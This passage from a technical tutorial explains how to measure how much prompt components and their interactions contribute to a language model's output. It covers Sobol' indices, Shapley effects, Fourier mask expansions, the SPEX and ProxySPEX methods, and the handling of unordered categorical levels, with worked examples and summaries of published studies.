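To test whether the model used these terms, the researchers subtracted them from the activations one at a time and let the model continue. Normally, the right month was among the model's top three predictions for 85% of the prompts with three different months. Subtracting the interaction between the first two months around layers 15–17 greatly reduced this accuracy, as did subtracting the three-way interaction in later layers. When the researchers kept only the mean and the three-way interaction in the later layers, the model did better than with its activations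 intact. They suggest that the other terms may interfere with the calculation at that stage.

Two further experiments support this account. Removing the interaction between the first two months at layer 15 prevented the three-way interaction from developing normally, so the later step seems to depend on the earlier one. Changing the part of the activations that represented the gap, without changing the prompt, shifted the predictions towards the month that the new gap implied.

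A regular pattern in an interaction was not enough to show that the model used it. The other two pairwise interactions also depended strongly on the gaps between their months, but subtracting them barely affected accuracy. In a control prompt that asked only for the month after the third one, pairs of months still produced such patterns, while the three-way interaction was close to zero.

The same sequence appeared in seven open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, and in tasks with weekdays and musical notes. All of these tasks have a definite arithmetic answer and only three components. The method also needs every combination of levels, so adding a fourth month would increase the grid from 1,728 prompts to 20,736.

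## Indices and methods that report interactions

A large gap between a component's first-order and total indices shows that the component takes part in interactions, but not which other components are involved. With three or four components, the analyst can report every interaction. With more, the analyst has to keep the summary readable by either dividing each interaction among its components or reporting only the largest interactions.

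### Pairs and groups

The *second-order index* of two components is the variance share of their pairwise term in the functional ANOVA:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_i, X_j])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} - S_i - S_j.$$

In the worked example, the instruction and the document together explain 0.96 of the variance. Subtracting their first-order indices leaves $0.96 - 0.16 - 0.64 = 0.16$.

Ten components have 45 two-way interactions, 120 three-way interactions and 1,013 interactions in total. The sampling design needs another hybrid table for each pair, so with $N = 1{,}000$ the pairs alone would add 45,000 runs. If each component is either on or off, running all 1,024 combinations gives every interaction.

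Second-order indices can miss large effects. In the five-clue rule of the previous section, each pair has an index of only 0.03 because most of the variance belongs to larger combinations. A better measure for a pair is the combined share of all the terms that contain both components. The analyst can get it from total indices:

$$ST_i + ST_j - ST_{\{i,j\}}.$$

Here $ST_{\{i,j\}}$ is the total index of the two components as a group, the average share of variance left when everything else is fixed. Terms with both components appear once in each single-component index and once in the group index, so they remain once after the subtraction. For two of the five clues, the result is $0.52 + 0.52 - 0.77 \approx 0.26$.

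Grouping can also shorten a report. In the arithmetic experiment of Lauziere and colleagues, an analyst could put the ten worked sums in one group and the instruction in another, which would reduce 2,047 shares to three. Based on the published regressions for GPT-OSS-20B, these are 0.63 for the instruction, at least 0.17 for the sums, and at most 0.20 for the interaction between the two. If the sums mattered most, the analyst could then divide their share.

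### Shapley effects

The *Shapley effect* of a component is its first-order index plus an equal part of every interaction that involves it:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{u \ni i} \frac{S_u}{|u|}.$$

$S_u$ is the share of the output variance due to the ANOVA term for the combination $u$, and $|u|$ is the number of components in $u$. A component gets half of each pairwise interaction, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on.

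Shapley effects come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how to divide a team's earnings among its members. Art Owen applied Shapley's answer to variance in 2014, and Song, Nelson and Staum named the result in their 2016 paper *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*. The components are the team members, and the variance explained by a group $u$ of components, $\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_u])$, takes the place of that group's earnings.

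Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, list four conditions for a division of this kind. The parts must add up to the whole. Two components that always add the same amount must get equal parts, and a component that never adds anything must get zero. If the payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each component's part must be the sum of its parts in the two. Shapley proved that only one division meets all four conditions. It can be calculated by fixing the components one after another in every possible order and averaging the explained variance each one adds. Suchecki and Florès divided R² among the lines of a persona this way.

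| Component | $S_i$ | Shapley effect | $ST_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction (worked example) | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Document (worked example) | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Persona (worked example) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Either component of an exclusive-or | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Each of five necessary clues | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

With independent components, Shapley effects add up to 1 because each share of the variance is counted exactly once. Each effect lies between the component's two Sobol' indices because $S_i$ leaves out the component's interactions and $ST_i$ counts them in full.

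Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo (2020), in *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis*, prove that a component's Shapley effect is never more than the average of its $S_i$ and $ST_i$, and equals that average only if the component has no interactions involving three or more components. The Sobol' indices are therefore enough to check whether every interaction is between two components, which is true if all the $S_i$ and $ST_i$ add up to 2. The sum is $0.84 + 1.16 = 2$ in the worked example and 2.74 in the five-clue rule.

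Plischke and colleagues see a need for Shapley effects only when the gap between $S_i$ and $ST_i$ is large or the inputs are dependent. (The section "Components that do not vary independently" covers the second case.)

### Estimating Shapley effects

Calculating directly over all orderings quickly becomes impractical, since ten components have more than 3.6 million orderings. Plischke and colleagues instead calculate the explained variance once for each of the $2^k - 1$ groups, which is 1,023 calculations for ten components. They consider up to 20 inputs feasible if running the model takes almost no time. A language model is much slower, but with a noiseless full grid all 1,023 calculations use the same 1,024 scores.

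For larger prompts, the analyst can sample the orders in which components are replaced. The analyst starts with a row of table $A$ and replaces its levels one at a time, in random order, with those from the same row of $B$. After each replacement, the analyst computes half the squared difference between the current score and the starting score, and credits the change in this quantity to the component just replaced. In the rows shown earlier, the score starts at 0.85. Removing the instruction lowers it to 0.45, so the instruction gets $0.40^2/2 = 0.08$. The document is the same in both rows, so it gets 0. Adding the persona raises the score to 0.55, which lowers half the squared difference to 0.045, so the persona gets −0.035.

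A single credit can be negative, but the average over many rows and orders is the Shapley effect times the variance. Each row takes $k+1$ runs. Goda (2020) uses this method in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* to estimate all the effects from $N(k+1)$ runs, the same number that the sampling design requires for total indices alone.

Sampling noise inflates these estimates too, but less than it inflates total indices. The starting score and each later score have independent noise, so the first replacement in every order is credited with the whole within-prompt variance in addition to its own effect. With random orders, each component's estimate rises by $\nu/k$ on average, where $\nu$ is the noise share.

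### What an equal split hides

Shapley effects don't reveal which components work together. An exclusive-or gives each of its two components 0.50, and so do two components with equal effects and no interaction. Rabitti and Borgonovo, in *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, make this objection and extend the idea to groups. For a pair, their index is

$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_{u \ni i,j} \frac{S_u}{|u| - 1},$$

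which counts the pairwise interaction in full, half of each three-way interaction that includes the pair, and so on.

Plischke and colleagues calculate Shapley effects and indices for pairs of inputs for a standard test function with three inputs. The third input has no effect on its own, and its Shapley effect of 0.12 is half of its interaction with the first input. The index for that pair is 0.24, and no other pair has an index above zero. Without the pair indices, the 0.12 could be mistaken for a small separate effect.

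Another answer to the objection is that the analyst asked for an equal split. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) includes equal sharing of interactions among its requirements for a measure of importance. But this makes the split a convention rather than a finding about the model. In the worked example, the document and the instruction each get half of their interaction, even though the document helps on its own and the instruction does nothing without it.

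The convention also makes Shapley effects unsuitable for deciding what to delete. In the previous section's example with five clues and a persona, each clue has a total index of 0.44 but a Shapley effect of 0.17, barely more than the persona's 0.16. This is because the clues and their interactions account for 84% of the variance, which is divided equally among the five clues. Song, Nelson and Staum argue that first-order and total indices can mislead even when used together. Shapley effects can too, so it is safer to report all three, along with the largest interactions.

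### Shapley values for a single response

Most language-model research that mentions Shapley values uses them to explain one output. SHAP, a popular method, does this by dividing the difference between one prediction and a baseline among the inputs. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) distinguishes this use from dividing the output's variance among the inputs. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) connect the two uses in a hierarchy that runs from a change in one prediction to the variance over the whole input distribution.

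The two uses of the Shapley value give different numbers. In the worked example, the full prompt scores 0.95 and the bare question 0.25, a difference of 0.70. The Shapley values split this difference into 0.20 for the instruction, 0.40 for the document and 0.10 for the persona. They are in units of the score, and a component that lowered the score would have a negative value. The Shapley effects, which are 0.24, 0.72 and 0.04 in the same order, are shares of the variance over all eight prompts and can't be negative.

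Single-output Shapley values and Shapley effects can differ greatly, as an exclusive-or shows. The statements "chickens lay eggs" and "dogs do not lay eggs" are both true, so a model that always answers correctly gives them the same score. The single-output Shapley values for changing the animal and adding the negation are therefore both zero, while their Shapley effects are each 0.50.

### The Fourier expansion over masks

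A prompt with hundreds of words or sentences has far too many interactions to calculate. Recent methods for such prompts look for the few large ones, using a different name for a formula that appeared in the section on surrogates. A *mask* specifies which parts of the prompt are present. With $x_i = +1$ for present and −1 for absent, any score that depends only on the mask has an exact *Fourier expansion*:

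$$f(x) = \sum_{u} c_u \prod_{i \in u} x_i, \qquad c_u = \text{average of } f(x)\prod_{i \in u} x_i \text{ over all masks}.$$

This is the regression with products, with no interaction left out. For the instruction and the document, the average is

$$\frac{0.95 + 0.85 - 0.35 - 0.25 - 0.55 - 0.45 + 0.35 + 0.25}{8} = 0.10,$$

the coefficient of $ab$ in the original formula.

If every part is present with probability 0.5, independently of the others, the squared coefficients are the variances of the ANOVA terms. The first section showed this for the worked example. It holds for interactions of any size, because multiplying two different products turns every shared component into a square, which equals 1, and leaves a product of the other components, which averages zero. Therefore

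$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sum_{u \neq \emptyset} c_u^2.$$

At other probabilities, $x_i$ no longer averages zero, so the analyst has to rewrite the expansion with the functions $\psi$ from the section on surrogates before squaring its coefficients.

The expansion also explains why the single-output Shapley values were zero for the exclusive-or. When all the parts go from absent to present, a product of two components, or of any even number, is +1 both before and after, so it adds nothing to the difference that the Shapley values divide among the parts. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) derive the general formula for Shapley values in *SPEX*, and it uses only interactions with an odd number of components.

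### SPEX

SPEX finds large Fourier coefficients without trying every interaction. It assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that those involve few components.

The method first runs the model on 256 masks, made by combining eight random patterns in every possible way. These masks can't distinguish all the interactions, so a Fourier expansion of the 256 scores gives 256 sums of many coefficients from the full expansion. If only a few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain just one large coefficient.

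To identify which interaction a coefficient belongs to, SPEX runs the 256 masks again with a fixed set of components flipped between present and absent. This changes the coefficient's sign if its interaction contains an odd number of the flipped components. In the worked example, flipping the instruction changes the sign of the coefficients of $a$ and $ab$, and flipping the document changes those of $b$ and $ab$. A coefficient that changes sign both times must belong to $ab$.

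With hundreds of components, the small coefficients in a sum can make some of the signs wrong. SPEX therefore chooses the sets to flip using a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications, whose decoder can recover the interaction despite a limited number of wrong signs. The whole procedure uses three separate groups of 256 masks. When SPEX identifies a coefficient in one group, it subtracts that coefficient from the sums in the other two, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its sum. It repeats this until it finds no more.

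SPEX's design calls for 31,488 runs for prompts with 93–215 components and 43,008 for those with 974–1,992. That is far fewer than testing every pair separately, since a thousand components have almost half a million pairs. For 8–11 components, however, the design calls for 16,128 runs, more than the full grid, which has at most 2,048 prompts.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on DistilBERT, a small text classifier, using the words of film reviews. They also tested it on Llama-3.2-3B, using two question-answering benchmarks. DROP requires operations such as counting and adding, and HotpotQA requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. For the reviews, the score was the logit for a positive verdict. For the questions, it measured how likely the model was to produce its original answer from the masked text. The table shows the average R² on 10,000 random masks per input.

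| Task | Components | Additive fit | Fit with all pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 0.66 | Too many pairs | 0.87 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | Too many pairs | 0.71 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 0.43 | Too many pairs | 0.67 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | Too many pairs | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
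| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | Too many pairs | 0.63 |

For the short inputs, thousands of masks are more than enough to fit 15 single effects, so the variance those effects leave unexplained comes from interactions. In HotpotQA, single sentences explain only 38% of the variance on average. Adding pairs raises this to 63%, triples to 77% and groups of four to 84%. Interactions are much larger here than in most of the measurements reported earlier, as expected for questions written to need more than one sentence.

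SHAP had a negative R² in most of these tests, so its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Its values can still be correct, because they only have to add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the full input and on the baseline.

For one HotpotQA prompt with 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction SPEX found was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini an altered version of the trolley problem in which the runaway trolley heads *away* from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model got this wrong 92.1% of the time. SPEX found an interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley" that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original problem.

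SPEX is better for finding interactions than for measuring exact variance shares. At an R² of 0.63, Panin's bound allows an index to be wrong by as much as 0.61. Kang and colleagues also warn that the method can fail if the score doesn't depend on just a few large coefficients.

### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy assumption

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by assuming that when an interaction is large, smaller combinations of the same components also have large effects. For example, if the interaction among three sentences is large, some of the pairs and single sentences within that group should also have large coefficients.

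ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and fits *gradient-boosted trees* to the scores. These are regression trees fitted one after another, each to the errors left by the previous ones. The algorithm then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, keeps the largest, and re-estimates them by regression if this improves the predictions.

The conversion is exact and simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a tree for the worked example splits on the document first and then, if the document is present, on the instruction. Its predictions are 0.90 with both, 0.50 with only the document and 0.30 without the document. At each split, the average of the two branches goes into the expansion unchanged, and half their difference goes in multiplied by the component. The branch with the document becomes $0.70 + 0.20a$ and the other is 0.30, so the whole tree is

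$$\frac{(0.70 + 0.20a) + 0.30}{2} + \frac{(0.70 + 0.20a) - 0.30}{2}\,b = 0.5 + 0.10a + 0.20b + 0.10ab.$$

This is the original formula without the persona.

Butler and colleagues tested inputs with 256–512 words from film reviews and DROP, 64–128 sentences from HotpotQA, and 60–85 image patches and caption words. For $n$ components, they used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 components. R² averaged about 15–25% higher than for an additive regression, and about 200 coefficients were enough. In the film-review and image-caption tests, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with roughly a tenth of the model runs. It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for the image model, because it also has to fit the trees.

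To test the hierarchy assumption, Butler and colleagues took the largest coefficients found by SPEX and removed one component at a time from each interaction. In more than 80% of cases on average, the smaller combination was also among the largest coefficients. This is good evidence for the inputs they examined, but they examined only 20 film reviews and 20 image captions, using two models that don't generate text.

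The assumption fails for a pure exclusive-or, which has a large coefficient for the pair and none for either component. A tree splits on whichever component most reduces its error, and here splitting on either one alone doesn't reduce it at all. The tree can find the interaction only if it happens to split on one of the two anyway. Butler and colleagues simulated a harder case, with ten interactions of five components each and no lower-order effects, and the boosted trees performed poorly.

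SPEX can identify a large coefficient from its signs alone, so it doesn't need the smaller effects. This makes it the better choice for prompts with negations or other words that reverse the answer, if the extra runs are practical. When only a few components are suspected of interacting, testing every combination is simpler and certain to find any interaction among them.

### Interactions that change while the answer stays the same

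Qin and colleagues, in the ICML 2026 study mentioned earlier, use another kind of interaction to measure how sensitive a model is to its prompt template. Their score is the log-odds of the correct answer, and their components are the words of a multiple-choice question and its options. An *and* effect applies only if all the words in a set are present. An *or* effect applies if at least one of them is. If the whole score goes into *and* effects, the effect of a set $S$ is

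$$I_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, v(T),$$

where $v(T)$ is the score with only the words in $T$ unmasked. For two words, this is the score with both, minus the scores with each alone, plus the score with neither.

Using both *and* effects and *or* effects can distinguish rules that have identical Sobol' indices. If a model needs both of two passages, the result is a single *and* effect of 1. If either passage is enough, the result is a single *or* effect of 1. Representing that second rule using only *and* effects would take three of them, +1 for each passage and −1 for the pair.

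The effects always add up to the model's score for every mask, but the same formula would reproduce any table of numbers. Qin and colleagues nonetheless treat the exact match as a theoretical guarantee that the effects explain the model faithfully. Their stronger evidence is that the largest 3–5% of effects come close to reproducing the scores for all masks.

Their metric, *interaction-based prompt sensitivity*, compares the effects under two templates that differ only in details such as capital letters and separators. After rescaling the effects so that the largest has a size of 1, it keeps those above 0.1 under either template and averages

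$$\frac{|I_S - I'_S|}{(|I_S| + |I'_S|)/2},$$

where $I'_S$ is the effect under the second template. The result is 0 if nothing changes. An effect that disappears or reverses sign counts as 2, and one that doubles counts as 0.67. In the question about which animal does not lay eggs, the effect of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.6242 to 0.6076, which counts as 0.03. The effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.5175 to −0.0594, which counts as 2.

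Across 50 open models, the averages ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Models with higher averages also tended to change their answers more often. Most of the large effects were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, because the score is the sum of all the effects and changes in opposite directions can cancel. When the answer did change, about half of the large effects reversed sign and only 2.7–6.8% kept roughly the same value.

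The effects were more stable in larger models and after supervised fine-tuning. Adding worked examples to the prompt also made them more stable, with the first example usually making the most difference. Effects were more stable in dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, than in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some, even when both used similar numbers of parameters per token. All four factors mainly stabilised effects that involve few words. The results were similar for open-ended tasks and for paraphrased or reordered instructions.

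Effects that involve many words were the least stable, perhaps partly because they combine many scores. An *and* effect of eight words adds and subtracts 256 scores. If a new template shifts each score slightly and independently, the effect typically shifts 16 times as much as a single score does. A Fourier coefficient instead averages over all the masks, so small shifts tend to cancel, which is partly why Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier expansion.

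The effects are also not variance shares, because they measure changes from a fully masked question. If each word is present half the time, an *and* effect of size $I$ among $d$ words applies to one mask in $2^d$, and on its own it has a variance of

$$I^2 \cdot 2^{-d}\,(1 - 2^{-d}).$$

For a single word this is $0.25\,I^2$, and for eight words it is about $0.004\,I^2$. A large change in an eight-word effect could therefore barely change the Sobol' indices. Qin and colleagues ran every mask of each question, so their data could be used to test whether variance shares are more stable across templates than the effects themselves.

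## Components with unordered alternatives

Personas, phrasings and documents have no natural order. A nurse doesn't come between a lawyer and a comedian, and no agreed number measures how far apart the three are. Sobol' indices need neither an order nor a distance, only the probability of each level. If component $i$ takes level $l$ with probability $p_l$, and $e_l = E[Y \mid X_i = l] - E[Y]$ is the effect of that level, then

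$$S_i = \frac{\sum_l p_l\, e_l^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

Listing the levels in a different order rearranges the terms of the sum but doesn't change its value. The total index averages variances over the same probabilities, so the order doesn't affect it either.

The sampling design needs only a small change. With $m$ equally likely levels, one hybrid row in $m$ on average repeats the original level, which wastes a run. To avoid this, the analyst can always draw a different level and multiply the estimated total index by $(m-1)/m$. For an on/off component, this gives the divisor of 4 mentioned earlier.

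The list of levels itself causes more trouble, and so do encodings and surrogates that treat levels as numbers.

### The share depends on the list of levels

Suppose one level of a component shifts the score by $d$ and the others don't change it. If the $m$ levels are equally likely, the component contributes $d^2 \cdot \frac1m\left(1-\frac1m\right)$ to the variance. The last column of the table shows the component's share of the variance when the only other component contributes $0.25d^2$ and the two don't interact.

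| Levels | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.250d^2$ | 50% |
| 4 | $0.188d^2$ | 43% |
| 8 | $0.109d^2$ | 30% |
| 20 | $0.048d^2$ | 16% |

The language model is the same in every row, and the share falls because the one influential level appears in fewer prompts. If that level kept a probability of one half and the other seven split the rest, the share would still be 50%. It therefore makes sense to assign probabilities to kinds of text before dividing them among individual texts. An analyst who gives "no persona" half of the probability and divides the other half among the personas can add a persona without changing how often prompts include one.

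A new level can also raise the share, as the two instructions that derailed GPT-OSS-20B did. Messing reports a more extreme case from the MMLU benchmark. With four versions of the prompt, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and the terms involving the prompt made up 2.7% of the variance of the estimated average accuracy. A fifth version lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses broke off early. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%. Both percentages are shares of the variance of an average rather than Sobol' indices, but they depend on the list of prompt versions in the same way.

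Messing excludes the fifth version because all versions should share the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. This rule is sensible for measuring sensitivity to wording, but someone studying the effects of careless prompts would want to keep the fifth version. The analyst should decide which versions to include before seeing the scores, because it is easy to drop whichever one makes the model look fragile afterward.

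### Levels as a sample of all possible phrasings

A researcher who tests eight paraphrases of an instruction usually wants to know how much wording matters in general, not how much those eight differ. *Analysis of variance* (Gelman, 2005) distinguishes the *finite-population* variance, which describes the levels in the experiment (here, the eight paraphrases), from the *superpopulation* variance, which describes the larger population they came from. The superpopulation variance is the one to use for predicting the effect of a new level. The formula for $S_i$ above uses the finite-population variance.

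*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies Herbert Clark's 1973 argument about language experiments to GPT-4. In Clark's example, two experimenters compare nouns with verbs. Each picks some of both and finds a statistically significant result. Each has tested only particular words, so neither result necessarily holds for nouns and verbs in general. Clark called the mistake of assuming that it does the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*.

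A developer choosing among three finished personas needs the variance among those three, which is the finite-population variance. This variance is often of interest for prompts, although *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"*, a published comment on Gelman's paper, argues that it is seldom of interest in general. Messing similarly treats judge models as fixed, because researchers usually choose them on purpose, but treats prompt wordings in the same analysis as a random sample.

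Suppose three phrasings, drawn at random from all suitable ones, have average scores of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. The variance among them is $(0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3 \approx 0.0067$. On average, this calculation underestimates the variance among all suitable phrasings, because the three scores lie closer to their own mean than to the mean of all suitable phrasings. Dividing by 2 instead of 3 (in general, by $m-1$ instead of $m$ for $m$ phrasings) corrects this and gives 0.01. If the other components contribute 0.02 and don't interact with the phrasing, the correction raises the phrasing's share of the total variance from 25% to 33%.

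Noise requires a correction in the other direction. If each of the three averages comes from 50 independent responses with a variance of 0.20, sampling error adds $0.20/50 = 0.004$ to the variance among them. Subtracting this leaves 0.006, and the share drops to 23%. Random-effects models, which Messing uses, make both corrections at once.

*Brittlebench* (2026) uses a random-effects model in which every question has its own set of altered prompts. In such a design, the third paraphrase of one question is unrelated to the third paraphrase of another, so the average effect of "paraphrase 3" is meaningless, and one can't separate the effect of wording from its interaction with the question. The variance within questions, after subtracting noise, is still a valid total index for wording. *Brittlebench* calls its prompt share an upper bound on the variance due purely to the alterations.

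### How many levels a sample needs

Correcting the bias does nothing about the uncertainty from having few levels. If the effects of the levels follow a normal distribution and there is no noise, the 95% confidence interval for the superpopulation variance is the estimate multiplied by these factors:

| Levels sampled | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 39 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8.3 |
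| 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 1.3 |

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) proposes using three phrasings of a scoring instruction to estimate the variance due to its wording. In 200 simulations with 210 responses each, the estimates were right on average, but a single study's estimate from three phrasings can easily be several times too low. Gelman's *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"* describes a superpopulation variance as inherently difficult to estimate from just five levels.

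In Haase and colleagues' creativity experiment, ten prompts explained 36.4% of the variance in originality. If the ten were a random sample and the other variances stayed fixed, the 95% interval for this share would be roughly 21% to 66%. That interval may be too narrow because the researchers chose the prompts deliberately, and no formula corrects for nonrandom selection.

If a procedure can write new phrasings on demand, a better design is to give every row of tables $A$ and $B$ its own phrasing, which the hybrid rows exchange as usual. With $N = 1{,}000$, the estimate uses 2,000 phrasings instead of eight, and it needs no correction for the number of levels if repeats are rare. The procedure also determines the population of phrasings that the results describe. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) again uses round-trip translation, so its shares describe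 sensitivity to that kind of rewording, which may differ from how users reword a question.

### One column per level

Most regression programs can't use a list of personas directly. They turn it into columns of zeros and ones, with one column for each level (*one-hot encoding*) or for each level except a reference (*dummy encoding*). Lauziere and colleagues used dummy encoding to turn their eight-level instruction into seven columns. At most one of the seven can be 1, so only 8 of the 128 possible rows of zeros and ones describe a real prompt.

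The columns are harmless in a regression, but treating them as separate inputs that vary independently causes problems. Suppose a persona can be a nurse, a lawyer or absent, each with probability 1/3, and the score is 1 with either persona and 0 without one. The persona is the only component, so its index is 1 and no interaction is possible.

Now replace the persona with two independent columns, "nurse" and "lawyer", each equal to 1 with probability 1/3. One prompt in nine should have both, but no such prompt exists and the language model has never scored it. The indices depend on the score that the software makes up for it:

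| Invented score for "nurse and lawyer" | First-order index, each column | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 (additive regression) | 0.50 | 0 |

With an invented score of 0, the columns form an exclusive-or, and 80% of the variance seems to come from an interaction between two personas that never occur together. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, call such effects *fictitious interactions*. The last row has no interaction but gives the wrong total variance, 0.44 instead of 0.22.

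Adding up the columns' results doesn't give the correct variance for the instruction. In the regression for GPT-OSS-20B, treating the seven columns as independent and adding their variances gives 2.04, while the true variance of the instruction's effect is 1.58. Similarly, for Shapley values of single predictions, Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) prove in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* that the sum over the columns generally differs from the value for the original variable, and that splitting the variable also changes the values of all the other variables. In their numerical example, the sign of the categorical variable's value depended on the encoding.

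Their remedy is to treat all the columns of a variable as one player in the Shapley calculation. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) reaches the same conclusion and uses the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. The remedy is simpler for Sobol' indices, because the analyst draws whole levels instead of individual columns and reports one index per component.

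The effects $e_l$ should be reported with that index. Each level contributes $p_l e_l^2$ to the component's variance. In GPT-OSS-20B, the two most harmful instructions contribute 72% of the instruction's variance. Effects measured from the component's average are preferable to regression coefficients because the coefficients change with the choice of reference level.

Lauziere and colleagues compute a Shapley value for each text another way. They average a text's effect only over prompts in which it could appear, so no prompt contains two instructions. These values correlate closely with the coefficients of their additive regressions (0.969 for Mistral-7B and 0.997 for GPT-OSS-20B).

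### An exact decomposition for categorical inputs

Ferrere and colleagues derive a functional ANOVA that works directly with levels. For each component, pick one level $r$ as the reference. Every other level $z$ gets a function that equals $1/p_z$ at $z$, $-1/p_r$ at the reference and 0 elsewhere. The function averages zero because the two non-zero values cancel once weighted by their probabilities. For a group $A$ of components, the functions are

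$$\phi_A^{(z)}(x) = \frac{\prod_{i \in A}\left(\mathbf{1}[x_i = z_i] - \mathbf{1}[x_i = r_i]\right)}{p_A(x_A)},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $p_A(x_A)$ is the joint probability of the levels that the components in $A$ have in prompt $x$. With the constant function included, there are exactly as many functions as prompts in the full grid. Each is uncorrelated with every function of only some of its components.

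The score is a weighted sum of these functions, and the weights $c$ solve a system of linear equations:

$$\Gamma c = \mu.$$

The matrix $\Gamma$ holds the average product of every pair of functions, and $\mu$ holds the average product of each function with the score. In the persona example with "absent" as the reference, the nurse function is 3 for the nurse, 0 for the lawyer and −3 for no persona. The lawyer function is 0, 3 and −3. The average square of each is 6 and the average of their product is 3. Each has an average product of 1 with the score, so

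$$6c_1 + 3c_2 = 1, \qquad 3c_1 + 6c_2 = 1,$$

and both weights are 1/9. The persona's term is therefore $+1/3$ for the nurse, $+1/3$ for the lawyer and $-2/3$ for no persona. Adding the mean of 2/3 gives back the scores 1, 1 and 0, and the variance of the term is 2/9, as it should be.

If the components are independent, this method gives the conditional averages of the first section but takes more steps. It becomes useful when some combinations are more common than others, because the joint probabilities in the denominator account for this. The variances of the terms may then not add up to the total variance (see "Components that do not vary independently").

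A full solution is practical for up to about 10,000 combinations, since the matrix has one row and one column for each. Ferrere and colleagues decomposed a classifier with 1,728 input combinations in 0.5 seconds and one with 12,960 in 54 seconds. The arithmetic grid of 8,192 prompts is below this limit. Six components with ten levels each would give a million combinations and a matrix with a trillion entries.

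### Data with missing combinations

Logs usually contain only a small part of the full grid. If they contain $r$ distinct prompts, $r$ suitably chosen functions can reproduce every score. Ferrere and colleagues choose them with a greedy algorithm that considers functions of single components first, then pairs, then triples. The algorithm keeps a function only if the ones already chosen can't reproduce it on the observed prompts, and stopping early gives an approximation.

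On a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms with 22 categorical attributes, 86 functions of single attributes reproduced a classifier's output almost perfectly, in 0.3 seconds. For a classifier of poker hands, where the class depends on combinations of cards, single-attribute functions explained almost none of the variation in output (R² of 0.003). None of the experiments used language model prompts.

When some combinations are missing, the decomposition is no longer unique. Suppose the logs contain prompts with only the instruction, only the document, or neither, but none with both. A mean and two separate effects fit any three scores exactly, so an interaction can't be detected from the data. The algorithm reports no interaction because it tries the simpler functions first.

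If two components always change together, the algorithm attributes their whole effect to whichever comes first. Ferrere and colleagues tested a formula with two identical inputs, $X_2$ and $X_3$, and the decomposition included $X_2 $ but left out $X_3$. They correctly describe this as a property of the data and not of their method, but a reader who sees only the result could conclude that $X_3$ doesn't matter. Rerunning the algorithm with the components in a different order would expose the problem.

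### Why level numbers mislead surrogates

Many surrogates require numerical inputs, but numbering the personas 1, 2, 3 and fitting a polynomial can make the persona's index depend on the arbitrary order. Take the same scores of 1 for the nurse, 1 for the lawyer and 0 for no persona. If these are levels 1, 2 and 3, a straight line fitted to the scores has an R² of 0.75. If "no persona" is level 2 instead, the best line is flat and its R² is 0. The persona's index would therefore be estimated as 0.75 or 0, although its correct value is 1.

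A parabola fits the three levels exactly under any numbering. Fitting $m$ levels exactly takes a polynomial of degree $m-1$, which is a complicated way of giving every level its own value. A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel has the same problem as the line, because the kernel assigns a higher correlation to the scores of levels 3 and 4 than to those of levels 3 and 8.

### Surrogates that respect unordered levels

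The safest surrogate fits a separate value for each level, as an ordinary regression with dummy columns does. It assumes nothing about which levels are alike, but it can't predict outputs for levels missing from its training data. It also needs many coefficients for interactions, such as $7 \times 9 = 63$ for a pair of components with eight and ten levels.

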